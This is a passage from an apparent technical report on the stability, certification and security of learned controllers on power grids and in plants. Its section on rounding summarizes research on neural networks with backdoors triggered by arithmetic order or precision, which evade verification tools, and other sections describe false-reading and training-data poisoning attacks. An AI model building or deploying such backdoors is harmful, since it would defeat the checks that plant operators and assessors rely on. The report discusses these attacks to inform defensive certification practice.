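Operators can practise more cheaply by scheduling periods without the learned controller. The alternate-day trials by Luo and colleagues, run to measure the savings, also tested the fallback dozens of times. If the learned controller saves 30 percent, running without it one day a month lowers the average saving only to 29 percent. Some of these days should be in hot weather, with extra staff present, and some should include a shift of manual operation. They also give the operator an up-to-date comparison of the two controllers and an early warning if the old rules no longer suit the plant.

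## Instability from many learned controllers on one grid

Envelopes, trips and fallbacks each protect one site. A controller can pass every test at its own site and still help destabilize a grid, because controllers at thousands of sites respond to the same price, frequency or voltage. If they all react at once, their combined response can be larger than the change that triggered it.

### A small model of the feedback

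Suppose total demand is $d_t$ units above its expected level at step $t$. The price rises by $a$ for each extra unit, and each of $N$ controllers then cuts its demand by $b$ for each unit of price. By the time they act, the original disturbance has passed, so their response is the new deviation:

$$p_t=a\,d_t,\qquad d_{t+1}=-N b\,p_t=-aNb\,d_t$$

After $t$ steps the deviation is $(-aNb)^t d_0$. The minus sign makes demand alternate between too high and too low. The swings die out only if the loop gain $aNb$ is below 1. With $a=0.01$ and $b=0.05$, this requires fewer than 2,000 controllers.

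| Controllers | Each step multiplies the deviation by | 100 units after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0005 | Nothing |
| 1,000 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | −1 | 100 |
| 2,500 | −1.25 | 931 |

Testing one controller alone wouldn't reveal the instability, since its own effect on the price is negligible. Its safety envelope wouldn't prevent the instability either, because every command can stay within the site's limits. On a real grid, the swings stop growing once every battery and charger is either off or at full power, but lines may be overloaded by then.

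The delay causes the trouble. If the price took the controllers' response into account immediately, the deviation would satisfy $d=d_0-aNb\,d$, which gives

$$d=\frac{d_0}{1+aNb}$$

For 2,500 controllers, that is 44 percent of the original disturbance. The same fleet therefore damps a disturbance when the price has no lag and amplifies it when the price lags by one step.

All three numbers change. $N$ grows as people buy batteries and cars, retraining can raise $b$, and the price slope $a$ depends on the state of the grid. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) models the German market with a price that rises with the cube of the demand left after wind and solar output. Doubling that demand quadruples the slope, which would raise the gain of 1,000 controllers from 0.5 to 2. A fleet that is stable on a windy night could therefore become unstable on a still winter evening.

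### Common signals and similar training

Controllers can also cause a surge without any oscillation, by drawing power at the same time. Suppose 10,000 car chargers of 11 kilowatts each run for one hour in ten. If their hours are set independently, they draw about 11 megawatts in total, rarely varying by more than 1 megawatt. If they have all learned from the same price history to charge at 3 a.m., they draw 110 megawatts at that hour.

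Thermostats can synchronize after an interruption. Suppose 10,000 air conditioners of 3 kilowatts each run a third of the time and together draw 10 megawatts. If a price spike keeps them off until every building is too warm, they all restart at once and draw 30 megawatts. *Functional role of synchronization* (2025) warns, based on theory rather than a recorded failure, that a large population of loads under distributed control can synchronize in this way and destabilize the grid. It discusses water heaters and argues that each one needs some information about the whole population to make synchronization less likely.

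Stability depends on the design of the price signal as well as on the controllers. Cavraro and Bernstein (2026), in *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior*, note that a badly designed price can synchronize loads or make the system unstable. They add that utilities struggle to estimate how strongly households respond to prices, because the responses are small and many other things affect consumption. Whoever sets the price therefore usually doesn't know $b$ in the model above.

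### Electric cars that follow one price

The most evidence comes from car charging. Hirth reviewed 44 studies of cars on local grids whose charging follows electricity prices, and nearly all found that the cars created a new peak in demand during the cheapest hours. Most of the reported peaks were at least double the peak in the comparison case. Six studies used field experiments or meter data, and five of them found a new peak under at least one tariff.

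However, 34 of the 38 simulations used fixed prices, so the cars could all charge in the cheapest hour without raising its price. Hirth simulated 100 German households with fixed prices and with prices that responded to charging across the whole country. When half the households had price-following cars, fixed prices raised the local peak by 260 percent, after adjusting for the extra electricity the cars used. A large rise is unsurprising, since 50 cars charging at 11 kilowatts draw 550 kilowatts, and the peak without them was 143 kilowatts. With responsive prices, the local peak rose by only 5 percent. Cars that could also feed power back to the grid raised the peak in exports by 115 percent with fixed prices and lowered it by 6 percent with responsive ones.

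The result depends on how quickly electricity retailers learn to predict the cars' response. Hirth calculates an equilibrium in which households have perfect foresight and retailers correctly anticipate how the fleet will respond. This matches the no-delay case in the model above, where feedback always steadies demand. Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that retailers don't yet anticipate such cars' response. If they set prices from yesterday's demand, the same feedback could move the peak to a different hour each day. The equilibrium also leaves out local clusters. One street where every household owns an electric car barely affects a national price, and Hirth's simulations still show new peaks there.

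The simulated cars were perfect optimizers. Learned controllers could do better or worse, depending on whether they trained with the rest of the fleet. In *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026), simulated consumers learned together under a price that depended on their total demand. Both their consumption and the price varied less than under a rule that took prices as given and ignored the future. *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026) cites earlier work in which independent chargers following a common price settled into a stable pattern. A shared price therefore does not always cause instability, but a controller trained alone on old prices has had no chance to learn how its own fleet affects prices.

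### Voltage controllers on one feeder

Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which can raise or lower the local voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power. Each inverter measures the voltage at its own connection and adjusts its reactive power by a set amount for a given change in voltage. Voltages along a feeder, the line that supplies a neighborhood, move together, so each inverter also responds to voltage changes caused by its neighbors.

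Russell, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control*, write the loop as a matrix version of the gain model:

$$v_{t+1}=J K\,v_t+\text{constant},\qquad\text{stable if and only if}\;\;\rho(JK)<1$$

Here $v$ is the vector of voltages, $J$ describes how reactive power at one location changes the voltage at every other, and $K$ contains the inverters' slopes. The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude and corresponds to $aNb$.

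For two neighboring points on a real feeder in Vermont, the entries of $J$ are all between 1.55 and 1.61, so an inverter affects its neighbor's voltage almost as much as its own. With a slope of 0.4, either inverter alone would have a gain of about 0.6 and be stable, but together they have a gain of 1.25.

The researchers then simulated a section of that feeder with 1,072 nodes and 30 inverters, which updated once a second. Slopes designed with a spectral radius of at most 0.999 were stable. This design left almost no margin, and when the researchers raised every slope by 10 percent, the voltages oscillated until they exceeded the grid's physical limits. These inverters also followed fixed rules, so the experiment is evidence about the shared feeder and not about learning. A learned controller adds the risk that its slope is steep in some range of voltages that nobody checked.

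Data centers could be part of a similar loop through the grid's frequency. *Modeling and Stability of Power Systems* (2026) describes data centers that cut their computing when frequency falls and increase it when work piles up. Both responses are useful, but the strength of each can affect whether the whole system is stable.

### Controllers that learn at the same time

Most RL methods assume the environment follows fixed rules. When several controllers learn at once, each one's environment includes the others, so the rules keep changing. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

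*Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 cars sharing a transformer that could not charge them all at once. Each car learned separately from its own data over 3,000 simulated days. The price followed solar output and did not depend on demand. A simple rule that always chose the cheapest times was optimal when the transformer had room for every car and the true price was known. When the transformer had room for only a few cars, the same rule earned the least and left the most cars short of charge.

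The team also tested a mixed fleet in which ten cars used PPO and ten used linear Thompson sampling, a simpler method that learns faster but assumes a fixed environment. With room for six cars, the simpler learners quickly found a good schedule, but their results got worse as the PPO cars adapted to them. The PPO cars took about 500 days to pull ahead, so an operator who tested the mixed fleet for a few months would have seen the simpler learners doing better.

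This was a slow loss of performance, not a growing oscillation, and 20 cars are too few to conclude much from about a national fleet. But the result suggests that a controller that works well today can't be left alone, because another company's update may make its policy a poor one even if that policy stays the same.

### Load altered through misled controllers

An attacker could try to cause a harmful swing in demand by feeding false readings to many controllers. Broda-Milian and colleagues studied the first step of such an attack in 2024, on the battery of one simulated building. Their strongest attack more than tripled the building's electricity use. It also increased a measure of how sharply demand changes from 1.09 to 17.46, which may matter more to a grid because supply has to match demand at every moment. But this attack changed temperature readings by several degrees at a time. An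 attack small enough to pass the team's main statistical test raised consumption by only about 10 percent.

The experiment did not model the grid. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which an attacker controlling less than 5 percent of total load could cause cascading failures by timing changes in that load well. If misled controllers raised their consumption by 10 percent, the attacker would have to mislead controllers responsible for half of all demand to move the grid's load by 5 percent. An attack on a few buildings would therefore inconvenience their owners without threatening the grid. This calculation uses average consumption, though, and a well-timed attack could have a larger effect for a few minutes.

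Shared designs make the attack easier to scale. If one vendor's policy runs in thousands of buildings that all use the same price feed, one forged price could reach them all. The swings can also spread to controllers that nobody has compromised, as they did in the simulation of 500 charging cars.

Training the controller against a learned attacker reduced the damage to the building's battery, but the controller then used more energy in normal operation. Broda-Milian and colleagues doubt that this trade-off is worthwhile in a home, but suggest it could be for a large storage plant.

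### Data centers that disconnect together

Large loads have already acted in unison on power grids. On July 22, 2026, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts in northern Virginia switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the transmission system. PJM (2026), the grid operator, calls it the largest such transfer in its history. Voltage and frequency spiked, and operators had to act quickly to balance supply and demand, according to an earlier notice from PJM (2026). They did so without lasting trouble.

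The data centers reacted to a disturbance on the grid, and similar protection settings are enough to explain why so many reacted together. Learned control was not the cause, but the event still shows how much load can leave a grid at once. PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing loads, and an amount equal to nearly two-fifths of that left together. A learned controller that moved computing work or cooling in response to a shared signal could cause the same kind of change, though probably more slowly.

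### Random delays, ramp limits and diversity

Suppose each controller moves only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way toward its new target at each step. The gain model becomes

$$d_{t+1}=\big[1-\epsilon(1+aNb)\big]\,d_t$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, 2,500 controllers shrink a disturbance to 55 percent of its size at each step instead of enlarging it, and the fleet stays stable up to 18,000 controllers. Random delays have the same effect on average if a random fifth of the controllers respond at each step while the others hold their last setting. The drawback is a slower response when the grid needs a fast one.

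Russell and colleagues tested this kind of smoothing on the Vermont feeder, with $\epsilon=0.05$ and slopes 25 times steeper than their stable design. Voltages settled in about 9 steps on average, compared with 389 for the original design. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a multiplier of −0.3 for a gain of 25.

A random delay is less effective at reducing a peak than at damping an oscillation. Britain's smart charging regulations of 2021 require home chargers to wait a random time, up to 10 minutes by default, before they respond to a signal. Hirth's cars needed about 5 kilowatt-hours a day at home, which takes 27 minutes at 11 kilowatts. If 50 of them start within 10 minutes of each other, all 50 charge at once for about a quarter of an hour. The delay turns a sudden jump into a ramp but leaves the peak at 550 kilowatts. Spreading the starts over two hours would cut the peak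 to about 125 kilowatts, but many cars would then miss the cheapest hour.

A hard limit on ramp rates has a different weakness, because it caps the oscillation without stopping it. If 2,500 controllers may each change demand by at most 0.01 unit per step, total demand can change by at most 25 units per step, and the oscillation stops growing at that size. It continues because the gain for small disturbances is still 1.25. Ramp limits protect well against a surge that operators could not follow, and they work best combined with smoothing.

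Diversity helps only if the controllers differ in ways that spread the load, such as in timing or in the price at which each one acts. By contrast, if half the fleet has $b=0.02$ and the other half $b=0.08$, the total response is the same as before. Using different learning algorithms is less reliable, as Rate and colleagues showed with their mixed fleet, because one group may learn to exploit the other.

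### Stability conditions in training

Designers can restrict what each controller can learn so that any policy it learns is stable when combined with the others. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) proves that learned frequency controllers are stable near the operating point if each one responds more strongly to a larger deviation. The proof treats time as continuous, so a controller that samples and acts with a delay also needs a limit on how steeply its response rises with the deviation.

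Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, set such a limit for voltage. They calculated a maximum slope for each inverter from a model of the power network, then built neural networks that could not exceed it. In simulation, these controllers did better than both linear controllers and unrestricted neural networks, so the restriction does not necessarily reduce performance. The slopes are valid only for the power network in the model, so a utility that rearranges its lines has to recalculate them.

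A separate limit for every inverter can be stricter than necessary. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, require only that the inverters' responses oppose voltage changes when added together. This lets an inverter use its neighbors' readings where a communication link exists. Each inverter must also move slowly enough toward its target:

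$$\epsilon<\min\left\{1,\;\frac{2}{1+L^2\|X\|^2}\right\}$$

$L$ is the steepest response of the controllers, and $\|X\|$ measures how strongly reactive power moves the voltages. If their product is 25, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.003, while the simple formula above allows 0.077. The limit is stricter because its proof covers nonlinear controllers. This limit applies everywhere in a linear model of the grid, but only near the operating point of a real grid.

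Both methods fix the policy before it goes into service. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) lets inverters keep learning. It proves that each inverter can calculate, from its own voltage record alone, how changing its slope would affect voltages across the whole feeder, so inverters that learn at the same time pursue one shared objective instead of working against each other. The exact result assumes that no outside disturbance arrives during the measurement, which is optimistic on a feeder with passing clouds. Someone who knows the network must also set bounds on the slopes to keep the feeder stable.

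A limit on total demand is easier to write into training, but it can still allow overloads if it applies only to the average. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), simulated buildings learn to keep their combined use of the grid below a threshold on average. A hundred buildings could meet an average limit of 100 kilowatts by drawing 500 kilowatts together for one hour in five and almost nothing otherwise, and overload their transformer each time.

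### Testing the whole fleet

A grid operator can measure the gain without access to anyone's policy. If briefly raising the price by one unit cuts demand by 50 units, and each unit of demand moves the price by 0.01, the gain is 0.5. Automated controllers' response should be easier to measure than that of the households Cavraro and Bernstein describe, because it is faster and larger. Keeping the gain below 0.5 would leave room for the fleet to double. The operator would have to repeat the test when vendors update their policies, and also when supply is tight, because the price then rises most steeply with demand.

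Simulation is the safer way to look for the limit itself. Engineers can connect copies of the real policies to a grid model and add more until disturbances stop dying out. This requires vendors to hand over their policies, or at least a version that others can run.

### Who is responsible for the aggregate

In the United States, responsibility for large computing loads is becoming clearer. FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC, which writes the country's grid reliability standards, to prepare mandatory standards for data centers and similar loads (Patel, July 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposed standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational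 Load Reliability Requirements*).

PJM's proposal would make computing sites of 50 megawatts or more stay connected through specified voltage and frequency disturbances. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones within a year. PJM still has to develop limits on how fast these loads may ramp. Those limits would be more relevant to a learned controller that shifts computing work.

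Responsibility for small devices is much less clear. The IEEE 1547 standard specifies the shape of an inverter's response to voltage, but as Russell and colleagues point out, inverters that comply with it can still be unstable together if their slopes are too steep. Size thresholds also miss small devices. Ten thousand 11-kilowatt home chargers add up to 110 megawatts, more than twice PJM's threshold for a computing site, but each charger is far below it. The vendor that updates the chargers knows how many there are and how they respond to price, while the grid operator knows how demand affects the price. Neither can calculate $aNb$ alone, so a sensible first step would be to require vendors to report the size of their fleets and how they respond to price.

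## Determinism, retraining and the certification of learned controllers

Learned controllers are hard to certify partly because they change after they are tested. When a plant retrains its controller or a vendor updates a whole fleet, the earlier tests cover software that is no longer running. The claim that neural networks are not deterministic, often given as another reason, is mostly wrong.

### Four different properties

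A controller is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever it has the same inputs and internal state. It runs in bounded time if it always produces its output before a known deadline. It is predictable if an engineer can tell roughly what it will do in an untested situation. It is verifiable if someone can show that it meets a requirement in every situation the requirement covers.

A frozen network, whose parameters no longer change, can easily be deterministic and run in bounded time. Suppose it takes 50 readings, passes them through two layers of 256 neurons and returns 12 setpoints. Each run needs 50 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 12 = 81,408 multiplications, whatever the readings are. But nobody can look at 81,408 weights and foresee how the network will respond to unusual readings. Nobody can test every case either. Even if each reading could only be high or low, there would be 2⁵⁰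 combinations, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about 36 years.

| Controller | Same output | Bounded time | Predictable | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID loop on a PLC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Frozen network with fixed arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Rarely | If it is small and the requirement is simple |
| MPC with a solver time limit | Not always | Yes | Mostly | In part |
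| Controller that learns as it runs | Only if someone restores the model as it was | Usually | Rarely | Only one version at a time |

### What breaks determinism and timing

Many RL policies assign a probability to each action and sample from those probabilities, which helps them explore during training. In operation, designers can have the controller take the most likely action instead, or record the random seed so that engineers can reproduce each decision.

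Rounding is harder to control. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in the standard 64-bit floating-point format, where, with rounding downward, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Parallel processors split a sum into pieces, and the order in which they add the pieces can vary between runs. The difference is usually far too small to affect a valve, but it can matter near a threshold, for instance if a chiller starts whenever a score exceeds 0.5.

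An attacker can also exploit rounding. Szász and colleagues built networks with a backdoor triggered by the order or precision of the target computer's arithmetic, so no sensor reading had to change. Every verification tool they tested was vulnerable because it analyzed an ideal network with exact arithmetic. A certificate for a network should therefore specify the processor and software libraries that run it. Fixed-point arithmetic can also close the gap between the verified network and the deployed one, because it can keep rounding errors within known bounds.

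A predictive controller can also give different outputs for the same readings if its solver stops at a time limit. Suppose the solver's first guess for a valve is 32 percentage points from the best position, and each iteration halves the gap. Ten iterations leave a gap of 0.03 points, but if the computer is busy and completes only five, the gap is 1 point. Limiting the number of iterations instead of the time makes the output repeatable, but engineers then have to show that the slowest case still meets the deadline.

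A controller that learns as it runs can respond to the same readings differently an hour later. To reproduce an old decision, engineers need a copy of the model from that moment.

### What assessors ask for

IEC 61508-3 is the software part of the functional safety standard IEC 61508. Developers who follow it trace each safety requirement through the code to a test, exercise the code thoroughly, use tools they can trust and control every change. ISO/IEC TR 5469 examines how far AI can meet these demands. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

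An engineer can point to the line in a PLC program that stops a compressor at a given pressure, but a neural network has no such line. Its training data and the score it was trained to improve take the place of a specification, so there are no separate statements to trace. Adding data to deal with one hazard can also change how the network handles another.

Code coverage, by contrast, is too easy to achieve with a neural network. Assessors want to know what share of a program's statements and branches the tests have run. A network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with few branches, so a single test can run nearly all of it while providing almost no evidence about how the network responds to other inputs.

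According to TR 5469, the tools used for training are difficult to certify because developers typically rely on off-the-shelf software such as TensorFlow. The software that runs the finished network is easier to certify.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 upward. The entry covers only that use of AI and was under review in 2024. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published in 2022 by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, criticized IEC 61508 for having no usable information on AI and said the revision then under way would not add any. The later draft does cover some AI software.

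### Where an optimizer fits in the new guidance

TR 5469 offers an example scheme that sorts AI by its connection to a safety function:

| Level | Role of the AI | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety-related system | No |
| B | Used only to develop one | No |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Separated well enough to have no effect on it | Possible |

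Its example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. An optimizer that runs a reactor closer to its trip limit fits, so under this scheme the optimizer should not learn during operation. To claim level D, the plant's operator would have to show that no setpoint the optimizer can write makes trips more frequent, which would be hard for most useful optimizers.

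The scheme also has three technology classes. Developers can build Class I technology to existing standards but need additional methods for Class II. For Class III, no adequate methods were known in 2024. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall mostly into Classes II and III. All of this is advisory, and an assessor may reasonably use a different scheme.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the planned successor. BSI, the British standards body, says existing general standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The new series has parts for requirements, guidance and examples, and covers how security threats can affect safety. According to DIN, the German standards body, engineers will use the requirements together with the applicable functional safety standards, so the series would supplement IEC 61508.

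Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have published guidance too. The European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace produced *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* in 2023. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out joint principles from the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators. None of these documents gives a plant operator a ready-made way to certify a controller that retrains itself.

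### How long testing takes

If failures happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, engineers need this chance to be no more than 5 percent:

$$e^{-\lambda T}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\ge\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

| Claim | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one plant |
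|---|---|---|
| Less than one failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| Less than one in 100,000 hours (enough for SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Less than one in a million hours (enough for SIL 2) | 3 million | 342 years |

A single failure during the test raises the required test time from 30,000 hours to about 47,000. Ten plants running the same version could finish the 30,000 hours in about four months, but a test that short would miss some seasons.

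The ENEOS controller's four years of operation total roughly 35,000 hours, minus maintenance shutdowns. That is about enough to support the weakest claim in the table, if the model stayed the same and someone recorded every failure.

When a controller is retrained, the operating record of the old version no longer counts as evidence that the new one is safe. If a controller retrains every day, each version runs for only 24 hours, and a day without failures shows only that they happen less than once every eight hours on average. Engineers can instead test the retraining process itself. If 1,250 daily versions in a row run without a failure, the process has 30,000 hours of evidence behind it. That evidence applies to the next version only if the next day's data resemble past data, and a poisoned log or a broken sensor would undermine that assumption.

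### Frozen models on aging equipment

Freezing the model preserves the test evidence, but the plant keeps changing. Suppose a controller has learned that running the cooling-tower fans at 60 percent speed gives water at 24 °C. After a year of scale buildup, the same speed gives 26 °C. This is concept drift, in which the readings look ordinary but the right command has changed. In data drift, the readings move away from the training data, as they might in a record heat wave or after the operator adds servers.

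Retraining can correct for the scale, but when a technician cleans the tower, a model trained on recent data is wrong by two degrees in the other direction, while the old frozen model is right again. Operators should therefore recheck the model after maintenance and also watch for a growing gap between its predictions and the measurements.

TR 5469 warns that updating software in a safety application is a major undertaking and recommends planning for updates from the earliest stage of design.

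### Changes that follow an approved plan

Process plants already control changes through a procedure called management of change. Someone describes the proposed change, engineers look for new hazards, and an authorized person approves it. Staff update the drawings, operating procedures and training before the changed equipment starts up. Plants usually exempt the replacement of a part with an identical one. A retrained model doesn't qualify, even if its file has the same name and size, because it may issue different commands.

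Reviewing every version by hand is impractical for a controller that retrains daily. If three engineers each spent two hours on every version, the reviews would take 2,190 hours a year, more than a full-time job.

The alternative is to approve in advance the rules for changing the model. TR 5469 calls these rules a model change protocol. The protocol covers foreseeable reasons for a change, such as scheduled retraining or a detected anomaly, and sets out what staff must do in each case. A protocol for a chiller plant might allow retraining on data from a fixed list of sensors, provided the network design and setpoint range stayed the same. A new version could enter service if it passed a set of tests and none of its setpoints in those tests differed from the previous version's by more than 1 °C. Any other change would need a full review.

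Small changes can still add up. A model that shifts a setpoint by 0.02 °C a day passes every daily comparison but ends the year 7.3 °C from where it started. Each version should therefore also be compared with the one that engineers originally approved. This would also help against an attacker who slowly poisons the training data.

Most of the tests in such a protocol have to run in simulation. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant can cover 30,000 hours of operation in 30 hours, but simulated hours can't replace the hours in the table above, because a failure that the simulator doesn't model will never appear. Regression tests are much better at showing that a new version behaves differently from the old one than at estimating how often either will fail. Developers shouldn't see all the test scenarios, or they may gradually tune the model to pass them.

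### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a given range. A network with one neuron is enough to show how it works:

$$y=x_1-\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad 0\le x_1\le 1,\;\;0\le x_2\le 1$$

A common type of neuron computes the $\max$ term. Suppose engineers need to prove that $y$ is never negative. A quick method tracks the range of each term separately. Both $x_1$ and the $\max$ term lie between 0 and 1, so their difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the proof fails. This range is too wide because the method ignores that both terms depend on $x_1$.

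The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If $x_1\le x_2$, the $\max$ term is 0 and $y=x_1$. Otherwise $y=x_2$. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ can be negative, so the requirement holds. Each further neuron may need another split, which can double the number of cases. Modern tools use tighter bounds to avoid most splits, and check many cases at once on graphics processors.

These tools compete every year. The 2025 contest had 16 main sets of problems and seven ranked tools, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 contest had 24 main sets and 13 tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or 94 percent, by either proving the requirement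 or finding an input that broke it. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | Stability within a region around the target |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safety across the whole range of states |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Correct turn advice in given situations |
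| Power-flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Grid limits roughly met when loads vary around a known case |
| Image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | Same label after small changes to one image |

The image classifier is by far the largest network in the table, but its check is of little use to a plant engineer because it covers only tiny changes to individual pictures. A controller has to be safe across its whole operating range, and the networks in the table that were checked that way have at most a few thousand parameters and six inputs. The example network, with 81,408 weights, is much smaller than the classifier, but proving a property over the full ranges of all 50 of its inputs could be much harder.

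Assessors also need to trust the verifier. In the 2026 contest, the winning tool gave one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none. The organizers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check.

A learned controller needs to be checked together with the system it controls, because each command changes the next readings. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this by analyzing networks together with equations for the systems they control. In four of its 12 test problems, the requirements did not hold. The tool proved that they held in six of the other eight, in half a second to about 14 minutes. It could not determine whether they held for a drone with 12 state variables or a spacecraft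 docking problem with four. The longest problems ran for 50 steps, which would be only about four hours for a controller that acts every five minutes.

Akinwande and colleagues call scale the central obstacle to formal proof. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that verification tools can express only some kinds of requirement, and that it is hard to build a correct and useful model of the environment for reinforcement learning. Where a proof is possible, though, it has a large advantage over field testing, because a 14-minute proof, unlike a 3.4-year test, can be rerun after every retraining.

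### Certifying only the envelope

For most plants, certifying the code that limits the controller is more practical than certifying the controller itself. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues make a similar case for vehicles and drones that use large AI models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). They propose placing the model in a Simplex architecture and concentrating formal proofs on the parts that engineers can specify. If the envelope meets the conditions of Wan and colleagues' theorem, engineers can replace the learned controller without repeating the safety argument.

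This approach handles frequent retraining better than the others, but it covers only what the envelope limits. A new version can stay inside the envelope and still waste energy, wear out motors or cause more trips. Operators still need regression tests and a record of trips for each version.

### Security patches and certified versions

A security patch can change a controller's commands without any change to the model, for instance if a new math library adds numbers in a different order. If the certificate covers a specific version of the software, installing the patch may require repeating the tests. Delaying the patch leaves a known flaw open, and a delay of several months would be hard to defend for a flaw as serious as the worst one AVEVA disclosed.

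Separating the certified envelope from the learned controller removes much of this conflict. Staff can patch the controller's server without changing the certified code in the PLC. They can replay recorded readings through the old and new installations and compare the commands, allowing for tiny rounding differences. If the flaw is urgent, the plant can run on its fallback in the meantime. The PLC will need patches too, but probably fewer if it runs little software and accepts few connections.

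## What IEC 62443, NERC CIP and the EU AI Act require

Functional-safety standards mostly deal with equipment that fails by accident. Other rules cover attackers and AI as such. IEC 62443 is an international series of security standards for industrial control systems. NERC CIP is the mandatory cybersecurity code for the North American bulk power grid, and the EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. This section uses two controllers to show what each one covers. The first is the chilled-water controller that sends setpoints to PLCs every five minutes, and the second is a similar controller that dispatches power plants and batteries.

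### IEC 62443: zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes it binding. To comply, a plant's owner must divide the control system into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and list the conduits, which are the communication paths between zones. The chilled-water plant might have one zone for the PLCs and sensors, another for the learned controller's server and a third for the vendor's training computers. Safety equipment should be in a separate zone. The conduits would carry setpoints to the PLCs, logs to the vendor and new models back to the plant.

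The owner then sets a target security level for each zone:

| Level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple methods and few resources |
| 3 | A sophisticated attack by someone who knows industrial control systems |
| 4 | The same, with extensive resources and strong motivation |

IEC 62443-3-3 turns these levels into technical requirements, such as authenticating users and restricting data flows. Two of them suit a learned controller quite well. One requires the system to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation, which amounts to a fallback. The other requires it to validate any input that affects control. A range check on each sensor would probably satisfy this second requirement, but it could miss false readings such as the 5 percent changes that misled Chen and colleagues'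 voltage agents.

A security level rates the barriers around a controller. It doesn't rate how the controller behaves once a false reading gets through them.

Another part, 62443-4-1, covers how suppliers develop products. It requires them to analyze threats, protect their development computers and signing keys, check the components they buy and provide security updates. Read broadly, these requirements cover the computer that trains a policy. They less clearly cover a simulator, which shapes the product but is not shipped with it. A plant owner who retrains the controller on site is doing development work, but the requirements were written for suppliers.

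The main technical parts of the IEC 62443 series don't appear to name trained models, training data or simulators. A model gets the same protection as any other file, so an intruder would find it hard to replace, but a model with a backdoor would still pass through the conduit if it were properly signed. An owner can close some of this gap without waiting for a new edition by listing the model, the logs and the simulator as assets and giving the training computers the same target security level as the controller.

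### NERC CIP: the 15-minute test

NERC CIP covers the bulk power system, broadly the generators and lines connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Under the standard CIP-002, utilities first identify the computers whose failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. They then rank their systems as high, medium or low impact, and most of the detailed rules apply only to the high and medium ranks. A control center that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one interconnected grid ranks at least medium.

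A learned controller that writes dispatch setpoints every five minutes issues three sets of commands in 15 minutes, and one bad set may be enough to harm the grid. If it tells 500 megawatts of discharging batteries to charge instead, the grid loses 1,000 megawatts of net supply within seconds. Backup equipment doesn't exempt the controller, because the definition ignores redundancy. A controller that only plans the next day's schedule probably falls outside the definition, since staff have hours to correct it, although a bad plan could still leave the batteries empty at the evening peak.

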